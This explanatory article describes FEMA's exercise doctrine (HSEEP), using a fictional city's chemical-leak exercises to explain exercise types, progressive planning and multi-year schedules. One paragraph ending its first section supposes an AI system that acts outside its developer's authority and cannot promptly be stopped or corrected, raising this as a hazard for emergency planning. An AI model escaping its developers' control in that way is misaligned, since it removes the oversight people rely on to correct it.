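# The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program: progressive exercises, after-action reports and corrective actions

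## What the exercise program is and the terms it uses

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the method that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes for planning, running and evaluating emergency exercises, and for correcting the faults they reveal. In an emergency exercise, the people who would respond to a disaster work through an imagined one while observers record how effective their plans and skills are. In the current edition, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), FEMA counts any event or activity as an exercise if it develops, assesses or validates plans, policies, procedures and capabilities, whether people talk it through or act it out. Both a seminar in a meeting room and a field deployment by several agencies qualify. In both, people learn their roles and meet their counterparts from other organizations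 when a mistake does little harm.

FEMA illustrates parts of the method with a fictional Central City, where several organizations respond to hazardous materials incidents and are confused about one another's roles. If the city held an exercise about a tank leaking a toxic chemical, the fire department, police and hospitals would learn before a real leak whether they agree on who closes the roads and who warns the public.

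Many organizations in the United States run exercises, and none directs them all. The largest are FEMA's National Level Exercises, which take place every two years and end in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The current one began in April 2026 and runs into 2027. In its scenario, cyberattacks aided by a transnational terrorist organization damage critical infrastructure. Participants include the State of Colorado and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. FEMA administers these exercises but does not directly choose their subject, and the priorities of the National Security Council's Principals Committee often guide the design. Reports on the results are not public. The Department of Energy and the Department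 of Health and Human Services also hold large exercises, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they are not required to coordinate these with FEMA's.

States, cities, counties, tribes and territories also hold exercises, and FEMA helps some of these governments through its National Exercise Program, a four-year cycle of exercises. The help is free and covers planning, scenario writing, conduct and evaluation, but FEMA takes requests only once a year.

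HSEEP is the common method behind much of this activity. FEMA calls it "doctrine", meaning standing guidance on how to do a job. The first volume appeared in 2002, and the January 2020 edition replaced one from 2013. Anyone may use the method. In the doctrine, FEMA encourages practitioners to "apply and adapt" it to their own needs and tells organizations that do not work with the federal list of capabilities to substitute their own. The Alabama Department of Public Health reports on its *HSEEP* page that it uses the program's principles for its exercises. FEMA's own national program follows the same method, according to the agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* page in October 2019, before the current edition.

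### Capabilities, targets and hazards

Most of the doctrine depends on the term "capability". FEMA defines capabilities as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective by performing related tasks, under specified conditions, to target levels of performance. Decontaminating people after Central City's chemical leak would be a capability under this definition, but a fire engine would not. The crews perform the tasks, the chemical and the weather determine the conditions, and the city decides how many people the crews must treat and how quickly. Someone has to specify the tasks, conditions and target level before an evaluator can judge whether the city has the capability.

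The federal government lists 32 core capabilities that it considers necessary for handling the greatest risks to the country. FEMA sorts them into five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Some of these words have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. Prevention, for example, refers only to stopping acts of terrorism. Work that makes a future flood or chemical leak less harmful falls under mitigation.

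The list comes from the National Preparedness Goal, a federal document that describes a prepared country as a secure and resilient nation with the capabilities it requires against the threats and hazards that pose the greatest risk. FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal* page gives natural disasters, pandemics, chemical spills, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks as examples. The list is national, but each community decides how much of each capability it needs and sets that amount as its capability target. An archived federal page on the *National Preparedness Goal* gives the example of a Midwestern city that judges itself at high risk of a catastrophic tornado and so sets a target for the number of shelters it will have in place.

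Jurisdictions set their capability targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA. According to FEMA's course page on the *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, a jurisdiction first identifies the threats and hazards that concern it, then gives them context, and finally establishes capability targets. In Central City, officials would first list a chemical release as a hazard. They would then describe a particular release, including the place, the time of day and the number of people in its path, and use that description to work out what the city must be able to do. The description determines the size of the targets, so officials who cannot describe a hazard in any detail can set only a vague target for it.

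FEMA wants these judgments to come from more than the emergency services. It calls the wider group the "whole community", which includes individuals and families (including people with disabilities), businesses, religious and community organizations, nonprofit groups, schools, the media and every level of government.

The National Preparedness System connects these pieces. According to a June 2026 Federal Register notice from FEMA, a jurisdiction assesses its threats and hazards, works out the resources it needs, compares them with what it has, invests to close the gaps, and uses training and exercises to make improvements and check that they work. It then repeats the assessment. Exercises come late in this sequence, so they test measures that the jurisdiction has already planned and mostly paid for.

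### The legal footing

Congress required national exercises after Hurricane Katrina, when a Senate investigation had documented how unprepared federal agencies and their partners were. Section 648 of the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, codified under the heading *Training and exercises*, requires FEMA's Administrator to run a national exercise program and hold national exercises at least every two years. The exercises must be as realistic as practicable and put the preparedness system under stress. Where practicable, they should simulate the partial or complete incapacitation of a state, local or tribal government, and participants should get as little notice as is appropriate and safe. After-action reports must follow promptly. FEMA must also offer model exercises that state, local and tribal governments can easily adapt.

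The same section ties the program to current risk assessments, including "credible and emerging threats". Congress added the words "and emerging" in October 2019, which gives FEMA a statutory reason to run exercises for hazards that have not yet caused a disaster.

The program's second basis is the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, which President Barack Obama signed on March 30, 2011. He ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to produce the national preparedness goal, with its core capabilities, and a description of the national preparedness system, including guidance for exercise programs. He also asked for assessments that use "clear, objective and quantifiable performance measures" against target levels of capability, and much of the vocabulary above comes from that request. PPD-8 replaced a 2003 directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy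 Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* says PPD-8 was intended to meet many requirements of the Post-Katrina Act.

Neither Section 648 nor PPD-8 mentions HSEEP. Section 648 assigns duties to FEMA's Administrator, and PPD-8 directs federal departments, so a city that doesn't use HSEEP violates neither. When a local body is required to hold exercises, the requirement comes from another source, such as the terms of a federal grant.

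The second basis, PPD-8, is also less secure than the first. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Donald Trump told his national security adviser to review preparedness policies, including PPD-8, with a view to revising, rescinding or replacing them. He gave the adviser 240 days, which ran out in mid-November 2025, and asked for a move away from the "all-hazards approach", which builds general capabilities for use in any kind of disaster. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), released in June, says this approach "has reached the limit of its utility". The strategy does not mention PPD-8 or HSEEP, and FEMA still cited PPD-8 as a basis for its exercise paperwork that month.

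The White House strategy calls for exercises that combine data modeling with simulations of disrupted environments, and for the government to quantify risk from realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is in tension with the statute's inclusion of emerging threats. A skeptical superior could cite the strategy against an exercise on an unprecedented hazard, even though the planner who proposed it could cite the statute. The statute has more authority, but it leaves FEMA to decide which emerging threats are credible.

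### Six principles, five phases and the larger cycle

FEMA builds the doctrine on six principles, which apply both to a whole exercise program and to each exercise in it:

- Senior leader guidance. Senior leaders give the program its direction and state what they want from each exercise. FEMA calls their early and frequent involvement the key to success.
- Informed by risk. An organization identifies its risks and their likely effects, and uses them to choose its priorities, objectives and the capabilities it will evaluate.
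- Capability-based, objective-driven. Evaluators judge performance against objectives that rest on capabilities, which lets an organization compare its present level with its target and find the gap.
- Progressive planning. Exercises in a program share a set of priorities and grow more complex over time. FEMA adds that this does not always mean moving through the exercise types in a straight line.
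- Whole community integration. Planners bring in people from outside government, where appropriate, at every stage from program management to improvement planning.
- Common methodology. Organizations that plan and evaluate in the same way, and with the same vocabulary, can exercise together and understand one another's findings.

The third principle shapes HSEEP the most. It requires evaluators of an exercise in Central City to report whether the crews could do what the city had decided they must be able to do. Otherwise, the exercise could count as a success because everyone attended and found it useful.

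The work has five phases. In program management, leaders and program staff set priorities for several years and decide which exercises will serve them. In design and development, a planning team turns those priorities into a particular exercise, drawing on risk assessments, existing plans and the reports of earlier exercises. In this phase, Central City's planners would choose the chemical and decide what they want to learn from the leak. Conduct covers the exercise itself, the preparations just before it and the first discussions just after. Evaluation means comparing what people did with the objectives and recording strengths and areas for improvement. In improvement planning, the organization turns those areas for improvement into corrective actions, which are specific steps that it assigns to someone.

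Evaluation is fourth in this order, but under the doctrine it begins when the planning team first meets to set objectives. An evaluator who learns the objectives only on the morning of the exercise will probably be in the wrong place to observe whether they are met.

These phases form the HSEEP cycle, which fits inside one stage of a larger loop that FEMA calls the Integrated Preparedness Cycle. The stages of the larger loop are planning, organizing and equipping, training, exercising, and evaluating and improving. An organization enters the HSEEP cycle at the exercising stage and leaves it through improvement planning, which feeds the corrective actions back into the larger loop. The remedy for a fault is often something other than another exercise. If Central City's crews could not talk to the hospital, the city may have to buy radios, rewrite a plan or train its dispatchers, and a later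 exercise can then test whether the change worked. An exercise achieves little if its corrective actions never get back into planning, buying and training.

### The scale of formal reporting

Nobody has a full count of the exercises that Americans hold, but FEMA estimates the paperwork for one part of the system. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, it expects 253 respondents to submit 471 responses a year, which would take them 14,458 hours, or roughly 31 hours per response, and cost them about $1.28 million.

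These figures cover a single federal collection of documents, so they are best read as a measure of what state, local and tribal governments send to FEMA. The collection consists of exercise reports with their improvement plans, multi-year preparedness plans, and requests for help from the National Exercise Program, so some of the 471 responses do not report an exercise. The count also excludes exercises that companies or federal departments hold for their own purposes. Considerable activity takes place outside the collection. FEMA (2026) publishes a quarterly compendium of training and exercise events for its Region 10 (Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington), and the January 2026 issue runs to 32 pages, though it includes only events of regional significance.

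Much of the program assumes that an organization can describe a good response in advance. That is a reasonable assumption for a chemical leak, since hazardous-materials crews have dealt with many. For some hazards, nobody has yet carried out a response and shown that it works, so the tasks, conditions and performance levels that define a capability are partly guesswork. One such hazard is an AI system that acts outside its developer's authority and that the developer cannot promptly stop or correct. Can a method that measures performance against known capabilities prepare anyone for such a hazard, and if only in part, which part?

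## The seven exercise types and what a progressive series assumes

Exercise types differ in how much they depend on a known response. In *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, FEMA sorts seven types into two families. In discussion-based exercises, people talk or play through decisions without deploying anyone. In operations-based exercises, they carry out response tasks in real time. FEMA expects discussion-based exercises to familiarize people with plans or develop new ones, and operations-based exercises to validate plans, which means checking that they work in practice.

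| Type | What people do | What they simulate | What they should have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to talks on plans, authorities and resources | Usually nothing | A report of the discussion and the issues raised |
| Workshop | Draft or agree on something together | Usually nothing | A plan, a procedure or an agreement to lend each other help |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss problems that a facilitator sets within a scenario | The incident and the whole response | Recommended changes to plans, policies and procedures |
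| Game | Make decisions under rules that determine the consequences | The incident, the resources and the effects of each decision | A check on plans, or an estimate of the resources they require |
| Drill | Perform one operation, usually within one organization | The emergency around it | A judgment on whether people can carry out the plan as designed |
| Functional exercise | Direct a response in real time from a command post or headquarters | The incident and, usually, the movement of crews and equipment | An analysis of how managers and staff performed |
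| Full-scale exercise | Respond in the field and at headquarters, with several organizations | The incident itself, and any organization that stays away | A check on plans, and an evaluation of the resources they require |

Any of the seven exercise types can also lead to an After-Action Report/Improvement Plan (AAR/IP), which records the findings and lists the corrective actions.

### Talking through the chemical release

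A seminar is the least demanding of the seven types. Presenters explain who has which powers, plans and equipment, and the audience mostly listens. FEMA recommends it as a starting point for an organization that is about to write a plan or make major changes to one. In Central City, the fire department, the police and the hospital might each give a short talk on what they would do if the tank leaked. If the fire chief and the police chief both say they have the authority to order an evacuation, everyone in the room learns of a conflict that no department could have found by reading only its own plan. The seminar won't resolve the conflict, because nobody there is assigned to do so.

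FEMA defines a workshop by its product. Participants work in small groups, look for consensus and leave with a document. Central City's officials might draft a joint procedure for chemical releases, and the drafting would bring out disagreements. Perhaps the fire department has always planned to send contaminated patients straight to the emergency room, while the hospital plans to lock its doors until someone has washed them. Both could accept the phrase "patients will undergo decontamination" at a seminar, but at a workshop someone has to write down who washes the patients and where.

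Officials write a plan at a workshop and test it on a particular case at a tabletop exercise. People confuse the two because both put the same officials around the same tables, often to discuss an imagined disaster. The facilitator of Central City's tabletop might announce that it is 5:30 on a weekday afternoon, that the tank is leaking and that the wind is blowing toward a school. Under the new procedure, the public health director decides whether to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. The facilitator then adds that the director is on a plane. If nobody knows who decides instead, the group has found a gap it missed while drafting the procedure for chemical releases in general. FEMA wants facilitators to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", which should make it easier to admit that nobody knows.

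A tabletop is harder to distinguish from a game. FEMA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), once recognized two kinds of tabletop. In DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007), the situation in a basic tabletop stays fixed, while in an advanced one a controller delivers pre-scripted messages that change it. An advanced tabletop can feel like a game, but its script doesn't depend on what the players choose. In a game, rules connect each decision to a consequence, so a poor choice at 6:00 leaves the players with a worse problem at 6:30. According to FEMA's online course page *Exercise Descriptions*, designers may write the consequences in advance or decide them during play.

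Competition doesn't reliably distinguish games from tabletop exercises. FEMA's definition of a game includes noncompetitive ones, and *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive tabletop program that ran for 270 minutes and involved 90 nurses from 30 healthcare institutions in Anhui province, China.

In Central City's game, one team would run the response at the tank and another would run the hospital. The rules would fix how fast the chemical cloud spreads, how many ambulances the city has and how long each trip takes. Suppose the first team closes the main road early, a sensible decision that drew no comment at the tabletop. Under the rules, the closure adds ten minutes to every ambulance trip, and the hospital team soon has empty treatment rooms. The teams can then play the same hour again with the road open. But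 if the designers guessed wrong about the cloud or the traffic, the players will learn the wrong lesson and probably be confident in it.

### Acting it out

In a drill, as FEMA defines it, people perform a single operation, usually within a single organization, and get immediate feedback. A Central City fire crew might set up its decontamination tent, connect the hoses and wash some volunteers, using real equipment and working in real time. The job might take 25 minutes instead of the ten the procedure allows because two firefighters cannot raise the tent in a breeze. Participants in a discussion-based exercise could not have discovered this unless one of them had tried it before.

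In ordinary speech, "drill" has a broader meaning than it does for FEMA. A paramedic nurse interviewed for *Identifying Key Indicators and Components of Earthquake Preparedness Exercises* (2026) recalled an earthquake drill that revealed weaknesses in ambulance staging, zone designation, triage (sorting patients by urgency) and transport to hospitals. FEMA would classify an exercise covering that many functions as something larger than a drill.

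A functional exercise combines several functions and shifts attention from the crew to the people directing it. It ranks above a drill in most diagrams, yet it is often less physical. The players sit in an emergency operations center, the room from which a city coordinates its response, and make decisions in real time, while the crews and vehicles they direct are usually simulated. Controllers in a "simulation cell" play the people who are absent, working from a timed list of scripted events. A controller on the telephone now plays the fire crew that struggled with the tent in the drill. Central City could learn how its separate functions interfere with one another. For example, the official who must approve the public warning might do that job well on its own, but spend half an hour on the line with the hospital while the warning waits in her inbox.

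In a full-scale exercise, unlike a functional one, people and equipment actually move. It typically involves several agencies or jurisdictions and extends from the management level to the operational level. Fire engines would drive to Central City's tank, volunteers would play the injured and ambulances would carry them to the hospital. Participants might then discover that the decontamination trailer blocks the only lane the ambulances can use. The functional exercise had not revealed this conflict because a controller had simply reported that the trailer was in place and the ambulances were on their way. DHS also allowed a mixed form, in which hospitals and operations centers away from the site could take part in a full-scale exercise at the functional level.

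This realism is expensive because a full-scale exercise needs a large site, close attention to logistics and someone to monitor the safety of props and special effects. It also usually runs only one scenario, and only once. Officials at a tabletop exercise can consider three wind directions in a morning, and players in a game can reverse a decision to see what would have happened otherwise. Each exercise type in the Central City series can reveal something the previous one could not, but the later types don't make the earlier ones redundant.

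### What "progressive" means

FEMA's planning principle calls for exercises that share common priorities and increase in complexity. In a progressive program, the series must also run over several years, and each exercise must build on the one before and test capabilities tied to the priorities. Seven exercises on seven unrelated hazards don't make a progressive program, however large the last one is. Two drills could form a progressive series if the crew fixed the tent problem after the first and held the second at night with twice as many patients.

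FEMA applied the idea to its national program in the *National Exercise Program Base Plan* (2011), which set out a two-year cycle of increasingly complex exercises with common objectives and participants from various levels of government. The first cycle was to start in January 2013.

Older HSEEP guidance presented the exercise types as building blocks. In the 2007 edition, DHS described discussion-based exercises as the normal starting point, workshops as the "second tier" after seminars, and operations-based exercises as the next level. DHS also let organizations hold any type on its own, so the seven types were not a required sequence. It told organizations to choose according to the capabilities they wanted to validate, the exercises they had already held and the resources they had.

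In its *HSEEP Revision Fact Sheet* (2012), DHS replaced the building-block approach with the progressive approach. The hospital system Yale New Haven Health explained in its *HSEEP 2013 Revision* that common objectives now link the exercises in a series, "rather than a linear progression of exercise types". FEMA keeps this idea in the 2020 edition but words it more cautiously, writing that progressive planning "does not always imply a linear progression of exercise types", so the usual order remains a reasonable default.

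Practitioners had reason to object to the idea that each exercise type is more complex than the one before it. Timothy Riecker, in *Preparedness Exercises*, reports that he has worked on workshops, tabletops, drills and functional exercises that were far more complex than some full-scale ones. A drill for one fire crew is simpler than a game with two teams and a model of the city's traffic, although drills come later in the list. Riecker is also unenthusiastic about the 2013 edition's advice that each exercise should build on the last "until mastery is achieved". The corresponding sentence in the 2020 doctrine doesn't include mastery as an end point.

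FEMA's course page *Continuum of Exercises* still orders the types by the commitment they require, from seminars at the low end to full-scale exercises at the high end. The order is fair on that measure, and misleads only if a planner reads it as a timetable or a ranking of difficulty. The doctrine does little to prevent that misreading, because FEMA doesn't explain in its definition what makes one exercise more complex than another.

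### Series that don't follow the order

Whether Central City can sensibly skip the first six types and go straight to a full-scale exercise depends on what it already has. If its crews have handled several real chemical releases under a written joint plan, they may have little to gain from a seminar, and the doctrine does not require one. If the city has no joint plan, the exercise will reveal faults, but the evaluators will struggle to explain them. An ambulance that arrives at the wrong gate could mean that nobody chose a gate, nobody told the driver, or the driver forgot. A workshop and a seminar, which need little more than a meeting room, would have ruled out the first two explanations.

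Practitioners who have been through such exercises give similar warnings. Another nurse in *Identifying Key Indicators and Components of Earthquake Preparedness Exercises* observed that high-level coordination often suffers when participants don't know the operational plans thoroughly. The research review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* summarizes a 2018 account of a real-time exercise in Ireland. Its lessons were that planners should not be too ambitious, that communication protocols were hard to carry out, and that people easily become confused about their roles in the chaos of an incident. Skipping steps may produce a spectacular failure that gets the mayor's attention, but the earlier exercises can reveal at lower cost that a city has no plan.

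An organization that holds only tabletops for years can still meet FEMA's definition of a progressive program. The scenarios can get harder while the priorities stay the same, and each discussion can start with the faults found in the last one. FEMA advises planners to "consider using multiple exercise types" but doesn't require it. A mayor's office mostly makes decisions in an emergency, so a long run of tabletops might cover most of what matters except time pressure. But a fire department would get no practice at physical tasks such as setting up a tent.

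Such an organization may also come to feel readier than it is. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 doctors in training took part in a tabletop, and researchers surveyed the residents before and after. Self-reported confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale (p = .011), and everyone who answered afterward agreed that the exercise was an effective educational tool. But scores on medical knowledge went from 63% to 64%, a difference well within chance (p = .873). The study is small, and 22 residents answered the first survey but only 13 answered the second, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge. Still, it shows why an organization shouldn't measure progress from one tabletop to the next by its participants' confidence.

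The hardest case is a series that follows the guidance but rests on a bad plan. Imagine that Central City's procedure puts the decontamination station in a parking lot by the river. Officials mention the lot at the seminar and write it into the procedure at the workshop. In the tabletop exercise, the lot is a gray rectangle on a map. The game's designers treat the station as available, and the fire crew drills in its own yard. In the full-scale exercise, controllers use a smoke machine (one of FEMA's suggested props) to represent the leaking chemical, and the smoke flows downhill into the parking lot and stays there.

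The error lasted so long because each exercise built on the one before. It also makes the crew hard to evaluate. The crew performed well against the plan, setting up the station on time and in the specified place, but in a real leak it might have poisoned its patients. A crew that ignored the procedure and set up on higher ground would have been right. FEMA leaves room for this conclusion because it wants full-scale exercises to focus on "implementing and analyzing" plans, and an analysis can find that the plan is wrong.

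The sensible next step for Central City is another workshop, perhaps followed by a tabletop with a contour map. Under the 2020 wording this is ordinary progress, though in the building-block model it would look like a return to the first step. The city might also have avoided the problem years earlier by inviting someone who knew how the chemical behaves in air to the first workshop, and no sequence of exercise types would have made up for that person's absence.

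### Research on the exercise types

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, cite recommendations to hold tabletops before more complicated operations-based exercises. The advice makes sense for cost alone. To test whether this order also produces better responders, researchers would have to assign similar teams to different series, such as three tabletops for one group and a tabletop, a drill and a functional exercise for the other. Both groups would then complete the same demanding exercise, and evaluators would score them without knowing which group was which.

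The studies reviewed here have simpler designs. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation*, researchers at a teaching hospital in South India trained 78 people, divided equally among emergency healthcare professionals, hospital administrators and community frontline workers. All three groups improved in every area the questionnaire covered (p < 0.001). But the training combined lectures, scenario walkthroughs and tabletop exercises with miniature figurines, and the researchers compared each group only with its own earlier scores, so the gains could have come mainly from the lectures.

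There is even less evidence on functional exercises. *The Effectiveness of Functional Exercises for Teaching Method Disaster Medicine* describes one for medical students, who were usually more involved than students in tabletops. This comparison is based on the researchers' past experience of tabletops, not on a control group. The students had also volunteered for the course, so they might have been keen participants in a tabletop too.

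The evidence for mixing methods is stronger than the evidence for any particular order. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (2026), a rapid review, includes a study in which lectures improved preparedness, and improved it more when combined with tabletop exercises. In another study, a program of workshops, tabletop activities and maneuvers led to sustained gains in competence. Both results fit the progressive approach, but they equally fit the explanation that people who receive more training learn more. Neither result shows what would have happened if the maneuvers had come first.

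Realism is the usual argument for operations-based exercises, but researchers don't always find it decisive. In *Exploring the relationship between shared identity and interoperability* (2024), a study of how emergency services work together, the researchers acknowledged that live exercises and simulations offer higher fidelity but chose discussion-based exercises, partly for logistical reasons and partly because these built on earlier interviews.

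It is also unclear how well exercises of any type expose gaps, although FEMA expects a well-designed exercise to identify areas for improvement. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants rated their exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. It also reports that, by their own assessment, countries responded better to the 2009 influenza pandemic because of joint regional exercises.

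Part of the trouble is measurement. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) concludes that more research is needed to establish whether the techniques for assessing exercises are effective and which of them is best. Publications on public health exercises also stalled during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025). The case for a progressive series therefore rests mainly on practical reasoning of the kind Central City illustrates, which depends on what the city knows before each exercise begins.

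### What each type takes for granted

A seminar requires the least prior knowledge. FEMA doesn't require participants to have existing plans, and it lists setting "objectives for future capabilities" among their goals, so officials can hold a useful seminar about something their organization can't yet do. A workshop doesn't require a working response either. It needs a specific issue and a clear idea of the product, which may be the first plan anyone has written.

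In a tabletop exercise, players apply "their knowledge and skills" to problems the facilitator presents, so they need some knowledge relevant to the scenario. If the goal is to validate a plan, they also need the plan. A group without a plan can still use the discussion to work out what one would have to cover, but the exercise is then close to a workshop.

Players can start a game without a settled plan, because FEMA lets them use it to evaluate "existing and potential strategies". But the designers must know what would happen after each decision. For Central City, they can consult people who know how chemicals spread and how long ambulances take. When nobody understands the hazard well, the rules are based on opinion, and winning shows only that a strategy works if that opinion is correct.

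FEMA makes the conditions explicit for drills: "clearly defined plans, procedures, and protocols need to be in place," and evaluators measure results against established standards. In 2007, DHS still listed developing new procedures as one use of a drill. FEMA's 2020 table instead lists validating procedures and evaluating new ones, which is possible only if someone has already written them. A drill also doesn't test whether the standard is a good one. If Central City adopts a new washing method and a standard of 30 patients an hour, a drill can show that the crew reaches 30 but not that the method removes the chemical, because the volunteers were never contaminated.

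Functional exercises extend the same assumption from one crew to a whole command structure. Players apply established plans under crisis conditions, and evaluators compare their behavior with those plans and with any standard practices that exist. For a full-scale exercise, FEMA also expects plans and procedures in which participants can demonstrate their roles. It says people "may have" developed the plans in discussion and refined them in smaller exercises, so those earlier exercises are not a formal prerequisite.

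FEMA describes a progressive program as one in which organizations address known shortfalls before they exercise the capabilities concerned. Central City would therefore replace any radios it knows are incompatible before the exercise, rather than pay for a full-scale exercise to confirm the problem. Because the program assumes this order, the operations-based types work best for an organization that believes it is ready and wants to find out whether it is right. An organization facing a hazard that nobody has handled may have to stay with seminars, workshops and exploratory games until it has a procedure worth drilling.

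## Planning workshops and multi-year exercise schedules

An organization that wants each exercise to build on the last has to decide well ahead which procedures to write, what equipment to buy and which courses to teach in between. It does this at an Integrated Preparedness Planning Workshop (IPPW), which produces an Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP). Until fairly recently, the workshop was called the Training and Exercise Planning Workshop, and the City of Los Angeles' *Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP) 2024-2026* (2026) was called a "Multi-Year Training and Exercise Plan". The broader name fits because the plan now covers new procedures and equipment as well as courses and exercises.

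### From a leader's guidance to a schedule

Senior leaders give guidance, and workshop participants use it to set priorities and a multi-year exercise schedule. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* sets no fixed interval for the workshop, so its timing depends on the program's needs and the terms of any grants. Most of the agencies described below hold one every year.

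FEMA suggests inviting the leaders who set direction and control resources; the managers of planning, training, exercises and grants; people who know the community's risks; agencies that would respond to a real incident; and representatives of the wider "whole community". Meeting together makes agencies less likely to plan the same exercise twice or to book the same few people for everything. The Washington Emergency Management Division's *2026-2028 Integrated Preparedness Plan* (2025) adds that participants should have the authority to make decisions for their organizations. Otherwise, a fire chief could cancel a drill that the department's delegate had agreed to.

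Participants weigh four groups of factors:

- Threats and hazards, both local and national, including risk assessments.
- Areas for improvement and capabilities. These include corrective actions from exercises and real incidents, weaknesses that people only perceive, and new equipment or training that nobody has yet tested.
- External sources and requirements, such as industry reports, national preparedness reports, security strategies and the terms of grants.
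- Accreditation standards and regulations.

FEMA doesn't say how much each factor should count. A facilitator leads a discussion, and the result depends a good deal on who attends and what they can document, because a corrective action backed by a report is easier to defend than a concern no one has documented.

The *Integrated Preparedness Plan* (2025) of Richmond, Virginia, shows what a planning workshop can produce. At a workshop in September 2025, participants named five threats: civil unrest or mass casualties, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, hazardous materials and climate. They chose five priorities for 2026 to 2028: coordination between departments, crisis communications, continuity of government services, planning for specific hazards, and a trained workforce. For each priority, the plan gives the matching core capabilities, the reason for choosing it, and the planning, organization,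 equipment, training and exercises that would support it. A calendar follows. The city, like FEMA, plans mainly by capability, so none of the five priorities names a particular hazard.

### Three years in Central City

Suppose that during a small leak in Central City last year, the decontamination crew could not reach the emergency room by radio, so ambulances brought patients to a hospital that wasn't expecting them. The city's corrective action is to give the crew and the emergency room a shared radio channel, and the fire department is responsible for it.

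At this year's workshop, the mayor says she wants the city to manage a chemical release without waiting for help from the county. Participants make coordinating that response a priority. The choice is easy because the city's risk assessment already lists chemical releases and the radio fault concerns the same response. The schedule below follows Washington's practice of planning the first year by month, the second by quarter and the third only by year.

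| When | Activity | What Central City does |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, February | Planning | The fire department, hospital and dispatchers choose a channel and write it into the chemical-release procedure |
| Year 1, March | Equipment | The city orders compatible radios |
| Year 1, September | Training | Firefighters, nurses and dispatchers learn to use them |
| Year 1, November | Drill | The crew sets up its tent and reports patient numbers to the emergency room by radio |
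| Year 2, first quarter | Planning | The city revises the procedure to reflect what happened in the drill |
| Year 2, third quarter | Functional exercise | Managers direct a simulated release while the hospital and dispatchers use the channel |
| Year 3 | Full-scale exercise | Crews, ambulances and the hospital respond together in the field |

The city needs to choose a channel first because the channel determines which radios it should buy. Training has to wait until the radios arrive. If the supplier delivers them in December, the city should postpone the November drill, in line with FEMA's advice to fix known shortfalls first. It should still exercise in the meantime, ideally with a short tabletop on how the crew would manage with telephones, because a real leak could happen before the radios arrive.

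The corrective action also stays on the schedule after a successful drill, because the November drill tests the channel with only one crew on a quiet morning. In the functional exercise, many people need it at once, and a nurse might wait ten minutes to speak. The city would then need a second channel or a rule about who may talk, and would take that new corrective action to the next workshop. If the fix takes a year, the city can postpone the full-scale exercise, which is one advantage of planning the third year loosely.

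Richmond's plan contains the same dependency. The city intends to write a crisis communications plan in 2026 and to train people on it "once finalized". In Oregon, however, some agencies may be exercising ahead of their plans. The Oregon Department of Emergency Management's *State Integrated Preparedness Plan 2026–2029* includes scores that emergency managers gave their own capabilities on a five-point scale. For continuity of operations, the ability to keep essential services running, the exercise score rose from 2.6 to 2.9 between 2023 and 2025, while the planning score fell from 2.9 to 2.5 and the training score from 2.5 to 2.2. These changes are small, and the scores are self-reported.

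### What published schedules contain

Indiana comes closest to the progression that FEMA describes. The Indiana Department of Homeland Security's *Integrated Preparedness 2026-2029 Schedule* (2026) has 27 entries, not counting the planning workshops. Ten are seminars or workshops, three are games, one is a tabletop, four are functional exercises and one is full-scale. Another five are listed only as discussion-based (two) or operations-based (three), and three have no type yet. No entry is labeled a drill, perhaps because individual departments usually run their own drills.

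The entries that the state itself leads follow a pattern of roughly one to two years per topic:

| Topic | Seminars and workshops | Tabletop or game | Functional exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Terrorism | First and third quarters of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Severe weather | First and third quarters of 2028 | Second quarter of 2029 | Fourth quarter of 2029 |
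| Not yet chosen | First and third quarters of 2029 | Not yet scheduled | Not yet scheduled |

Indiana's regions do something similar on a smaller scale. The north, for example, moves from a seminar or workshop on damage assessment in 2026 to an operations-based exercise in 2028. Each series keeps to one subject and increases in complexity. The schedule doesn't show whether the functional exercise on terrorism will test faults found at the tabletop six months earlier. That depends on how the planners use the tabletop's report. If the later exercise doesn't test those faults, the series will increase in complexity without building on what the tabletop found.

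Washington's plan is closer to a list of separate obligations. It has 20 lines of exercises, some of them repeated quarterly or annually. Seven concern a single nuclear plant, the Columbia Generating Station, and seven prepared the state for the 2026 soccer World Cup. The other six include exercises with the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and the Department of Energy. Some exercises within these groups follow a progression. For example, the plant's dress rehearsal was due in February 2026 and its evaluated exercise in March. But no common priority connects the plant's food-control drill to a police exercise for the World Cup. The plan covers only activities that the state supports, though, and Washington's counties and cities have their own plans.

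Oregon's plan is much larger, with about 300 expected exercises split almost evenly between discussion-based and operations-based types. The state would like more discussion-based exercises, so that people are better prepared for the larger ones. It also thinks it undercounts workshops, because many organizations hold them without calling them exercises.

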